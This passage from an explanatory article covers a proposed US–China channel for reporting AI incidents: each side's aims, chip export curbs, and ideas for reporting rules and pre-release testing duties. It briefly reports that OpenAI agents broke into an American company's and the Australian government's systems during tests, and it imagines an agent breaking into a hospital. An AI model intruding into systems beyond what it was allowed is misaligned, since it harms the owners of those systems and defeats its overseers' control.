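The channel would not have covered the best-known incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents entered the systems of an American company and of the Australian government, and nobody has established who attacked Taiwan's systems. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that other countries may follow the precedent of a US–China mechanism. If they did, a government in Australia's position would not have to wait for the company responsible to email it.

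### What each side wants

The Trump administration presents the channel as a way to manage a race that it intends to win. Bessent said in September that the two leading AI powers should become more transparent. In his November speech, he said he hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, and later told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead".

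Before the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He said China took the same position. Xi sounded more interested in new arrangements, and spoke at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In its account of the talks, China also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

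Beijing also wants a larger role in deciding how the world governs AI. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, argues that China should take a full part in discussions of AI and that more countries should have a voice. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials favoured the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI. The disagreement about who should make the rules is sincere, although China could also expect more influence in a forum where many governments share its distrust of American technology companies.

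On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without buying the hardware. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders still met, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

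Bessent argues that the chip restrictions and the military agreement are unrelated. His argument has some merit, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on measures to deal with accidents while they were still building missiles, and a government can report a stray AI agent without slowing its own AI industry. Chan adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks.

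But competition could discourage China from using the channel. Bessent told CNBC that any AI attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that American companies must stay ahead as a defence. The first claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's intrusions. If a Chinese company told Beijing that its AI agent had broken into an American hospital, Chinese officials could reasonably fear that Washington would use an honest report to argue for further chip restrictions. An agreement not to use accident reports this way would reduce that fear, though Congress could still use a report that became public.

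The same negotiators also handle both trade and AI, so an argument over tariffs or minerals could lead either government to postpone a meeting on AI, even if both still wanted the channel. But Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents, which many technical officials lack. The governments could keep this advantage and still protect the channel by having a technical office run it day to day and stay open regardless of the trade talks.

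### The November round and what could follow

People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that the September meeting left little time for details and that both sides planned to take up specific questions in November. Yuyuan Tantian suggested starting with common definitions of a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. It also wanted the two sides to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report.

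Getting the two governments to report their own incidents may be the hardest problem, because no court can punish the United States or China for keeping quiet. The main risk for a government that hides an accident is that its rival will not believe its next explanation. The two sides could make hiding accidents riskier by reviewing incidents together each year, as American and Soviet naval officers did. Each side could then ask about any incident it had discovered that the other had not reported.

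American specialists expected less. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was for each side to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. Sisson expected no major breakthrough, but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit may have been close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

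The United States and China have good reason to begin regular contact even if the rules take longer. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Staff who exchanged a test message every week would find wrong telephone numbers and confusing translations while nothing was at stake. They could also rehearse an accident like the one at the port. Regular contact would not guarantee an answer in a real crisis; North Korea, for example, has stopped answering lines that it used every day.

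*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, argues that the talks should go beyond reporting and next address what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties could prevent some incidents instead of only explaining them afterwards. Both of OpenAI's intrusions happened during its own tests, so the duties would have to begin before testing. Chan considers a comprehensive arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but companies could adopt testing rules without one.

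Abiri's article, published on 24 November, still described the next round as due that month. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November and had been discussing the agenda and participants online and in person. It remains unconfirmed whether the round took place that day or settled any of the questions the September texts left open.

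Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They will have to divide their attention there between AI and trade. According to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and they are already arguing about supplies of rare earth minerals and new Chinese regulations on foreign companies.
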